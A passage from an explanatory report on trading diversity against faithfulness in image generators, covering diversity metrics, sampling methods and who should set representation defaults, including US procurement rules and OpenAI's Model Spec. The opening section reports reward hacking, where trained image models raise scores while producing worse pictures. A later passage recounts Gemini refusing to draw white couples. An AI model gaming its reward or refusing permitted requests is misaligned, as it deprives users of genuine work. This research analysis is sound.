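Experiments with image models show training that raises the score and makes the pictures worse, which researchers call reward hacking:

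- *GARDO* (2025) describes training with a reward for legible text in the picture. An existing method, Flow-GRPO, raised the text score at the cost of image quality. GARDO's own method kept better quality and more diversity.
- *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried a wide range of rewards. The models consistently reached high scores with unrealistic pictures full of visual errors. The paper also notes an earlier report that models fine-tuned with a method called DRaFT sometimes lost diversity and repeated patterns specific to the reward.
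- *Explore or Converge?* (2026) shows typical results for simple animal prompts and lists mode collapse and repeated structures among the common symptoms. It blames the practice of applying the same reward to every denoising step, although the steps do different work.

These experiments mostly concern image quality and general variety. The 88/12 split is calculated from the formula, so a developer would have to measure how much a particular reward model shifts details such as gender.

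### Scores that reward the wrong variety

Diversity scores are easy to raise with useless outputs. As Albuquerque and colleagues point out, a model that produced random noise would score as highly diverse, because no two noisy images are the same.

A more realistic mistake is to add a diversity bonus that ignores the prompt. Suppose a team scores sets of pope pictures by the share that are men, plus half the entropy of gender in bits. If q is the share of women, the score is

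(1 − q) + 0.5 × H(q)

The score is 1 with no women and reaches its maximum of about 1.16 when 20% of the popes are women. Reducing the bonus to a quarter of the entropy lowers the highest-scoring share of women to about 6%, but no positive bonus lowers it to zero. Entropy rises so steeply near a share of zero that the first few inaccurate popes always add more to the score through the bonus than they take away through lost faithfulness.

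*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes a general form of this problem in reinforcement learning for image models, where adding the diversity of a group of images to the reward can change which behaviour is best. The paper's method, DRIFT, instead rewards the change in diversity from one denoising step to the next, which is intended to leave the best behaviour unchanged. The paper still warns that a model may exploit the bonus at the expense of its main task.

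Methods that add variety without training can fail in a similar way. CADS (2023) adds noise to the numerical form of the prompt early in generation. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Breaking the Lock-in*, compared CADS with several alternatives, including their own, DAVE. They generated ten pictures for each of 1,000 object names from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The table shows part of the results.

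| Model | Method | Vendi | Recall | Precision | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Default | 1.71 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.295 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Guidance lowered to 2 | 2.05 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.286 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | CADS | 2.09 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.291 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | DAVE | 2.50 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.294 |
| SANA1.5 | Default | 1.59 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.292 |
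| SANA1.5 | Guidance lowered to 2 | 1.80 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.283 |
| SANA1.5 | CADS | 2.32 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.262 |
| SANA1.5 | DAVE | 2.15 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.288 |

Precision and recall mean something different here than in DivBench. Precision is roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real photographs in a reference set, and recall is the share of those photographs that the generated pictures resemble. The Vendi scores are averages over prompts.

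On SANA1.5, CADS scored highest on both measures of diversity, Vendi and recall, but its precision fell by half and its pictures matched their prompts less well. A team that considered only the diversity scores would have chosen the worst method in the table.

Two diversity scores can also disagree. When Kwon and colleagues raised the guidance setting on Stable Diffusion 3 from 3 to 10, the Vendi score rose from 2.54 to 4.19, which on its own suggests that stronger guidance increased variety. But recall fell from 0.052 to 0.035, and was lower still at settings in between. Pfrommer and colleagues found that guidance exaggerates the features of each kind of picture, which may make the pictures look more different from one another even while they cover fewer of the possibilities.

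### Whether more variety must cost faithfulness

DAVE targets an early stage in the loss of variety. Kwon and colleagues averaged Stable Diffusion 3's internal features over the whole image. In the first few steps, when the layout forms, these averages were almost the same whatever the starting noise, with a similarity of 0.975, which fell to 0.756 by the last steps. DAVE shrinks the average during roughly the first 15% to 20% of the steps so that differences in the starting noise affect the layout more.

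For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the table shows a large gain in variety at almost no cost. Other results were less favourable. On FLUX.1-dev, the same version of DAVE raised recall from 0.31 to 0.60 but lowered precision from 0.82 to 0.69. Kwon and colleagues also varied how long DAVE stays active:

| Share of steps with DAVE | Recall | Precision | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.254 | 0.821 | 0.313 |
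| 10% | 0.456 | 0.698 | 0.307 |
| 15% | 0.492 | 0.692 | 0.306 |
| 20% | 0.562 | 0.622 | 0.303 |
| 25% | 0.583 | 0.588 | 0.299 |

Each step down the table increases variety but lowers precision, so anyone who can adjust only this setting faces a trade-off. But different methods have different trade-off curves. When Kwon and colleagues plotted the Vendi score against image quality and prompt match, DAVE had a better curve than CADS and another method, SPARKE. A developer who switches to a method with a better curve can gain variety while giving up less quality and prompt match.

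Other sampling methods show the same pattern. *TPSO* (Meng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes small changes to the numerical form of each word in the prompt, chosen so that the variants differ from one another while the prompt as a whole stays close to its original meaning. In a test on 5,000 captions with ten pictures each, the Vendi score with Stable Diffusion 3.5 rose from 2.8 to 7.0 and the prompt-match score hardly changed (32.07 to 31.93), but precision fell from 0.645 to 0.576. In a smaller test, letting the variants move further from the original meaning increased variety and weakened the match to the prompt.

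In *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026) push apart the internal features of pictures in the same batch. They then run these features through the same part of the model again, which pulls them back towards realistic values. One setting controls how much of this correction to keep, and keeping less gives more variety but less faithful pictures. They also found that adding noise directly to the unfinished pictures corrupted them, while adding it to the internal features mostly preserved their structure.

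Precision in these studies measures resemblance to the reference photographs, so a picture can match its prompt perfectly and still score poorly. The prompt-match score is closer to faithfulness, but it covers the whole picture and may not reflect one wrong detail, such as a pope's gender. The curves therefore show a trade-off between variety and realism more clearly than one between variety and faithfulness.

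**Long prompts.** A longer prompt usually fixes more details, so some loss of variety is correct, but models may lose more than they should. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* used 1,000 prompts, each 250 to 450 words long. For a sample of these, the researchers generated pictures from the first sentence, the first three sentences and the whole prompt, using six starting noises for each. The Vendi score, a measure of variety, fell as the prompts got longer in every model they tested.

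The pictures also became more alike in details the prompt hadn't mentioned, such as hairstyle and background. That part of the loss is under-diversification. The paper explains the overall fall with an inequality in which outputs have no more entropy under a long prompt than under a short one. This is reasonable for most added details, but it can't hold for every prompt. Adding "in a comedy where anyone can be elected" to "a pope" widens the range of people the picture can show.

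Kwon and colleagues found a similar fall, from a Vendi score of 2.05 for basic prompts to 1.51 for complex ones. DAVE raised the score for complex prompts to 2.01, about as high as basic prompts had scored without it, but slightly lowered their prompt match, from 0.321 to 0.311. Models were therefore producing much less variety than complex prompts allowed.

Albuquerque and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that greater diversity need not reduce faithfulness. They asked people to compare sets of eight pictures from five models, using 86 pairs of an object and an attribute, such as apples and their colour. People found Imagen 3 significantly more diverse than the older Imagen 2.5. Both models had the same average score for matching the prompt, 0.9591 out of 1, so the extra diversity came with no measurable loss of faithfulness.

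The paper also reports that Imagen 3 was more diverse than Muse 2.2, a third model with the same prompt-match score. But its table of human judgements shows no significant difference between the two, so the comparison with Imagen 2.5 is more reliable. The prompts were also short and left out people. Nearly any good model can draw an apple, so the faithfulness scores may have been too close to the maximum to reveal a difference.

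One such pair of models is enough to show that greater variety doesn't always come with worse faithfulness. A developer may still be unable to make an existing model more varied without losing some faithfulness, and the sampling studies suggest that this loss usually occurs once the easy improvements have been made. This fits the earlier finding that the mathematical limit on entropy applies only when one set of answers has to satisfy both goals.

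### Lost variety that does no harm

A fall in a diversity score isn't always harmful. If an image model stops drawing the occasional female pope, for example, its entropy falls but its pictures improve. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) makes a related argument about text.

Many researchers have found that fine-tuning, which teaches a language model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, makes its outputs more alike. Cheng and colleagues object that earlier comparisons ignored length. Fine-tuned models tend to write longer answers, and longer texts repeat more words, so some common measures understate these models' diversity.

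Their own measure, Canopy Entropy, adds up the model's uncertainty at every step of an answer, including its uncertainty about when to stop. They also calculate the entropy rate, which is the uncertainty per token (a word or part of a word). They compared original and fine-tuned models on sentence completion, mathematics, coding and story writing, and found three changes:

- Total uncertainty generally fell after fine-tuning, by amounts that depended heavily on the task.
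- In the original models, longer answers tended to become more predictable per token. After fine-tuning, this relationship mostly shifted in the other direction.
- The correlation between entropy rate and differences in meaning nearly tripled, after controlling for length, task, prompt and type of model.

Suppose one model always gives the same answer in 64 equally likely wordings, and another gives four equally likely answers, each in a single wording. The first model's outputs have 6 bits of entropy and the second's have only 2, but the second model is far more useful to someone who wants ideas.

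This is a good argument against treating every lost bit of entropy as a loss to the user, but it doesn't show that fine-tuned models offer enough variety. A model's uncertainty could correlate strongly with meaning while the model still left out most of the good answers. The models that kept comparing time to a river were still failing, even if they used entropy better. To tell harmless losses from harmful ones, a tester has to check which details stopped varying and whether the request had left them open.

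### Safeguards

A team can avoid many of these problems by building the distinction between fixed and open details into the score. For each prompt, the steps would be:

1. List the fixed details and set a target distribution for each open one.
2. Generate a set of outputs and check every fixed detail. An output with any of them wrong fails.
3. Among the outputs that pass, measure how far each open detail is from its target, using the total variation distance described earlier.
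4. Multiply the share of outputs that pass by one minus the average distance.

In the earlier example, System A shows women in half its doctor pictures and none of its pope pictures, while System B shows them in a quarter of each. If only gender counts and the target for doctors is half women, System A scores 1 on both prompts. System B scores 0.75 for doctors, because it is 25 percentage points from the target, and 0.75 for popes, because the quarter showing women fail. Conditional entropy ranked System B higher. Under this score, a female pope can never earn a diversity bonus, and varying an open detail beyond its target gains nothing.

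The pass-or-fail check also helps with the 88/12 problem. If every acceptable picture of a doctor gets the same reward, exp(r/β) is the same for all of them, and in theory training does not change their relative proportions. A team could treat picture quality the same way by setting a minimum standard and giving no extra reward above it.

However, the check isn't enough without the diversity part of the score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that if a model can't reproduce the ideal mixture of acceptable outputs exactly and β is small, training tends towards fewer and fewer answers. This is because a model that always gives one safe answer can score higher than a varied model that occasionally fails. The prediction is only qualitative, but it is a good reason not to set β too low.

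Teams should also track errors in fixed details, the shares of open details, and picture quality separately throughout training. They should repeat the measurements at several guidance settings and keep at least one measure out of the training reward. For example, *Reward Score Matching* (2026) trained image models to do well on GenEval, a test in which software checks whether the requested objects appear. A separate measure of prompt match also improved, but PickScore, which estimates human preferences, slipped late in training. The paper attributes this to GenEval favouring simple pictures that its software can easily recognise. An average of the three scores could have kept rising while people liked the pictures less.

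## Who should set the boundary

A company that makes an image generator has to answer three questions about a prompt such as "a US Army nurse in a field hospital".

| Question | In this example | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What do the facts fix? | In 1944 the nurse has to be a woman, because the Army Nurse Corps took no men until 1955 | Records, and evidence of what the user meant |
| How should the open details vary? | Today's army has male and female nurses, so somebody has to choose the mix | A judgement about what the pictures are for |
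| Which error is worse? | Without a date, the system may draw a man for someone who meant 1944, or leave men out for someone who meant today | A judgement about who bears the harm |

The first question has right and wrong answers. If a million users voted that the corps took men in 1944, they would be wrong, and a historian could show this from the regulations. No one can answer the other two by consulting a record. Research helps, for instance by measuring how pictures change people's guesses about a profession, but two people can accept all of it and still want different targets.

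Different parties can answer the three questions, but much of the argument over Gemini treated them as one. Gemini's images of 1943 soldiers were factually wrong, and correcting them doesn't determine how many of the doctors it depicts should be women.

### Developers and the businesses that use their models

The developer of an online service is the only party that can see what its model produces for all users. A user who asks for a picture of an engineer and gets a man can't tell whether the model draws men half the time or 97% of the time. The developer can measure the share and change it. This argument for letting the developer set the boundary is weaker for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer never sees what they produce on other people's computers.

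The main argument against letting the developer set the boundary is that fear of bad publicity skews its judgement. A single image of a female pope is easy to share as an error, but no single image shows that women are missing from a thousand pictures of engineers. A company that wants to avoid bad headlines will therefore tend to treat the first error as much worse, even if the second does more harm. The developer's choice also affects people in many countries who have no say in it. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Collective alignment* (2025), writing that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

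A business that builds a product on the model knows more than the developer about how people will use the pictures. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a request fixes the person's gender. A history publisher that considers a wrongly varied detail ten times as bad as a wrongly uniform one should keep the gender the same, because 20% is above the 1/11 threshold given by the earlier rule. A stock picture agency that considers the two errors equally bad should vary it. A single setting chosen by the developer would be wrong for one of them.

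Each business sees only its own pictures. If a thousand businesses keep the developer's default because changing it is extra work, the public sees the same narrow range of pictures, although no business intended that. A business may also give its customers whatever they already expect.

Some suppliers advise businesses on the target. In *Addressing bias in models*, Pruna AI, which provides image models, suggests drawing people's attributes at random from prepared lists. Its example list has six broad ethnic categories. It recommends choosing weights to "encourage balanced representation, not to mirror real-world inequalities or stereotypes". This answers the second question openly, so people who prefer workforce statistics can see what they disagree with. Pruna AI also warns against "artificial quotas", although a fixed weight is hard to distinguish from a quota. A business that applied the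 list to every prompt would repeat the problem with the 1943 soldiers, so it would still have to check what each request fixes.

### What user choice settles

The user knows best what the request meant. If someone types "a knight" and then explains that the picture is for a game, no company or legislature has a better claim than that user to decide whether the knight can be a woman. When the user has stated a detail, the system only has to follow it, whether the request is for a white couple or a Black one.

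Letting users choose settles the dispute only for requests in which they specify what they want. Everyone who types only "an engineer" still gets a default, which somebody chose or allowed the training data to produce.

A small calculation shows how much the default matters. Suppose it shows 4% women among engineers, about what Stable Diffusion draws, and one user in five asks for equal numbers of men and women. The share of women across all the pictures is then

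0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 4% = 13.2%

This is still below 16%, the share of American engineers who are women. The pictures would reach that share only if more than a quarter of users asked for equal numbers of men and women.

Many of the people affected by a model's outputs never make a request themselves. For example, a teacher might pick a generated illustration of a profession to show to thirty pupils. The teacher may choose well, but neither the pupils nor the people in that profession can override the choice.

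Requiring users to choose an ethnicity before generating each picture of a person would not fully remove the need for a default, because the model would still need a target mix for users who ticked "no preference". Someone would also have to write the list of ethnicities, and few people would put up with a form each time.

### Asking the public

The public could choose the default, since it affects them. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes the behaviour the company wants. They largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some of it where they didn't.

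The survey is a useful check on the general rules, but it doesn't produce a target for who appears in pictures. Two people can agree that a model should be fair while one wants 16% of the engineers it depicts to be women and the other wants 50%. OpenAI also ran the survey and decided which disagreements to act on, so the public's role was only advisory.

The small tool trials described earlier are the closest evidence about pictures. They show that preferences differ, but they had too few participants to establish how common each one is.

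A survey could ask for a number directly, but the result would depend on how the answers were combined. Suppose 100 people say what share of pictures of "an engineer" should show women. Forty want 16%, 25 want 30% and 35 want 50%. The average is 31.4% and the median, the middle answer, is 30%. If the last group exaggerates and asks for 100%, the average rises to 48.9% but the median stays at 30%. If everyone prefers targets closer to their own, the median would also win a vote against any other number.

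Taking the median of people's preferred shares can fail when a detail has several possible values, because the medians may not add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide the pictures among three ethnic groups, and each wants 60% for a different group and 20% for each of the other two. The median for every group is 20%, so the medians add up to only 60%, and someone has to choose a rule for assigning the remaining 40%.

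Any such vote also depends on who takes part. Americans and Nigerians would probably choose different mixtures of people for the prompt "a doctor", and a global sample would match neither group's choice. A majority could vote to leave a small group out of the pictures. A public process would therefore need some protection for minorities that a vote can't remove. No one should use it to decide historical facts, such as who served in the army in 1944.

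### The US order on "woke AI"

A government can enforce a rule, and in a democracy voters can remove the people who wrote it. But a government can also punish companies whose views it dislikes, and the next government may reverse the rule.

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its first example is a "major AI model" that drew people of the wrong race or sex when users asked for pictures of the Pope, Vikings or the American founders. According to the order, this happened because the developer had trained the model to put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. The order doesn't name the model, but the description fits Gemini. Its second example is another model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but accepted the same request for other groups.

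Raghavan gave a narrower explanation for Gemini than the order, which attributes the whole failure to the wish for diversity. He blamed tuning that failed to account for requests where showing a range of people was wrong. If he is right, the errors in the historical pictures came from varying details that the prompt had fixed, and a company could correct that and still vary the people in pictures of doctors.

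The order binds the heads of federal agencies. They may buy only large language models developed according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual requests truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must not manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its outputs, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

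Companies can still sell other models to private customers. The order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" in the private market. It also defines a large language model as one that produces "natural-language responses", so its rules don't directly cover the image generators in its own examples.

The first principle covers details that the facts settle, and a model that drew female popes for users who wanted real ones would clearly violate it. The second covers how details left open should vary, and it is much harder to apply. The order's description of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which, read literally, could cover any deliberate target for an open detail.

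But the order also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, to let vendors satisfy the second principle through disclosure. They could publish the model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A company that published its target for "a doctor" could reasonably argue that it had complied.

### From the order to contracts

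OMB issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025. The memo repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to include the two principles in new contracts for language models and, where practicable, in existing ones. National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules there too.

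Every vendor has to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, instructions for users, and a way for users to send feedback about outputs that break the principles. An agency that wants more can ask for:

- the system prompts, especially those that tell the model what to do when information is missing, contradictory or open to interpretation
- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests
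- the kinds of output that its filters block
- controls added by a company that resells somebody else's model
- changes made to comply with another government's regulations.

An agency could use the first of these to find out about a diversity instruction that ordinary users never see. For image generators, however, agencies need only use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding which documents to request. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

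The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, spent most of 2026 writing contract terms. Its draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was meant for all its contracts for AI capabilities. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), the draft named DEI as an "ideological dogma" that developers may not program a system to favour. Contractors who lost a contract for breaking the principles could have had to pay to remove the system.

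The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system complied. The June draft dropped that qualification and required them to ensure compliance, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the revised terms.

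The final version, which took effect on 19 October 2026, is milder. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when a user asks for facts or analysis. The government can still run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend use of the model at any time. If it ends a contract because of the contractor's failures, the contractor's share of the removal costs can't exceed 25% of the affected order.

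The clause covers chatbots, AI agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Many chatbots can also generate images, so the government will get some image generators as part of chatbots. But the accuracy requirement applies to requests for facts or analysis. A request for a picture of the signing of the Declaration of Independence might count, but a request for a picture of a doctor for a clinic's leaflet probably wouldn't.

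Such rules are hard to write without a target. One requires a contractor to report, within seven days, any significant change that materially increases "output bias". Suppose an update raises the share of women among the engineers in a model's outputs from 16% to 30%. The update has increased bias relative to the American workforce but reduced it relative to equal shares, so the contractor can't tell whether to report the update until somebody chooses a target.

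### The case for the order and the case against it

Trump defended the order by saying that "the American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). A more careful defence is that the government is a customer, and any customer can decide what to pay for. An agency that published pictures of historical figures with the wrong race or sex would misinform the public. The order also does not restrict private sales, and it tells OMB to avoid being too prescriptive.

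Critics mostly object that it is unclear what the neutrality principle forbids. Brookings asked what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" would mean in practice, since it surely couldn't mean that algorithms must favour discrimination. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also found GSA's phrase "unsolicited ideological content" unclear. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that she supports testing for bias but fears officials could label some content ideological and refuse to work with the company that produced it.

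That article takes its title from Jessica Tillipman's reaction to the removal of most references to the principles. Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, considers the requirement unworkable both technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, thinks the final clause leaves less room for political pressure than the drafts did, but he expects that an official could still use words such as "objectivity" to coerce a vendor. The government can also still ask contractors for documents and testing methods related to the principles.

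Hickok (2026), writing for the legal website Lawfare, makes nearly the opposite complaint about the OMB memo. She argues that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. Both criticisms can be right, since a rule that is too vague for honest companies to follow can also be too weak to catch careless ones.

Another problem with the neutrality principle is that it covers only judgements that developers build in intentionally. A default that comes from the training data is unintentional, so a model that draws 4% women among engineers seems to comply. A developer who deliberately raised the figure to 16%, to match the workforce, might have to defend the change as free of ideology, even though the new pictures would show the profession more accurately. On this reading, the neutrality principle favours leaving defaults alone even where the truth-seeking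 principle would favour changing them. The problem is less serious if officials accept the disclosure option.

### Rules that pull towards representation

Other rules push in the opposite direction, although few were written for image generators. In April 2025, three months before Trump's order, OMB told agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* to adopt AI while keeping "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". An agency therefore has to avoid both "ideological" and discriminatory outputs.

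American housing law comes closest to a rule about who appears in pictures. The Fair Housing Act prohibits property advertisements that indicate a racial preference. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit over 20 years of property advertisements to proceed. The complaint alleged that the advertisements had shown hardly any Black people as potential customers. It relied on the pattern across many advertisements, which is a distributional property in this report's sense. A rental agent who illustrates every listing with an image model whose people are 96% white by default may therefore be taking a legal risk that the model's developer knows nothing about.

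The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Drawing a doctor for a leaflet isn't a high-risk use, so the requirement would rarely apply to an image generator directly. But a developer who rebalanced a general-purpose model for European customers might have to tell an American agency about it, because the US Office of Management and Budget lets agencies ask about changes made for foreign regulators. Such a request doesn't make the change illegal, but it gives a company selling in both markets a reason to keep separate settings for each.

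### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it said that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent. An underspecified request is one such situation.

OpenAI divides authority among three parties, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The company writes the Model Spec, sets the limits and trains its models to respect them. Developers, meaning the businesses that build on its models, direct their own applications within those limits. Users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

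OpenAI's Model Spec gives users a good deal of control over their own requests. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a user can explicitly override any principle that the document places at user level, and can override some weaker guidelines just by implying a different wish. The revised spec also adds several pages on how the model should use earlier conversations and other context. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to what it knows about the user without generalising too far or overriding details of the request.

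He quotes a passage that applies to hidden diversity instructions. According to the passage, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement for that person's. This would rule out showing a user a female pope on the assumption that the user would, on reflection, prefer a more inclusive church. The passage is less helpful for the prompt "a doctor", because the user may have no preference about the doctor's gender and the model still has to choose how to depict the doctor. According to the passage, the model should also consider how users might respond to consequences they had overlooked, which could support offering a more varied set of doctors if the model is open about it.

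Mowshowitz objects that the answers to many of the document's new examples are too obvious to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A request for a doctor would be a better test, since every possible mixture is open to some objection.

OpenAI also writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI "that more people can access, understand, and help shape". Understanding an image model would require more than general principles, because a promise to be fair or careful gives people nothing to check. Once OpenAI disclosed that DALL-E 2 used world-population weights, people could discuss whether those were the right weights.

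### What a legitimate arrangement would need

People who disagree about who should have the final say will also ask for different safeguards.

| Who has the final say | What would make that acceptable |
|---|---|
| Developer | A published target with reasons, and outside tests of whether the model meets it |
| Deploying business | Access to the developer's settings, and responsibility for the pictures it shows to others |
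| User | A view of any change to the prompt, and a way to undo it |
| Public | A representative process, protection for small groups, and a public response to the results |
| Government | A rule precise enough to test, and an appeal to somebody outside the agency |

The same four measures would be somewhat useful under most of these views, so a company could adopt them before people agree on who should set the boundary.

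Under a policy of disclosed defaults, the company would publish which details it varies, the target for each and the source of the figures. For "a doctor", it might list a target of equal numbers of men and women, the date of the last change, and its reason for choosing that target, such as that most users want a character and not a statistic. Outsiders could then generate a few hundred pictures to check whether the model meets the target. A company that deliberately left the default alone would publish the measured shares instead, because outsiders couldn't work them out from the statement "we add nothing".

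If the system rewrites a prompt, for example from "a doctor" to "a female doctor in her fifties", the user should be able to see the new version. Only the user knows what the request meant, and seeing the rewrite lets them catch changes to details that should have stayed fixed. Urman and colleagues noted that company websites typically don't offer this yet. A small link beside the picture would be enough, because most people won't want to read a paragraph about every image.

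Users should be able to override the system's changes by restoring the original prompt, specifying a detail or choosing another mixture, and the system should apply the same rule to every group. Gemini failed to do this in February 2024, when it refused to draw white couples. Some limits on overrides still make sense, for example when someone wants to advertise a flat with pictures that signal which races are welcome. The company should explain such a limit when it applies it, instead of quietly changing the picture.

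Nizam and Davis designed their system to make the target "explicit and contestable", but they don't claim to know which target is correct or to prevent biased ones. Publishing a target lets people object to it, but someone also has to consider the objections and reply. OMB's memo sets a low standard for this, because a vendor can meet its feedback requirement with a general inbox.

A better procedure would separate complaints about facts from complaints about values. If a user points out that the Army Nurse Corps took no men in 1944, the company can check the regulations, correct the system within days and add the prompt to its tests. One well-documented complaint should be enough. Facts can't settle an objection to showing equal numbers of male and female engineers, and ten thousand similar messages may only reflect an organised campaign. The company could collect those objections, review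 the target once a year with outside participants, and publish its reasons whether or not it changes the target.
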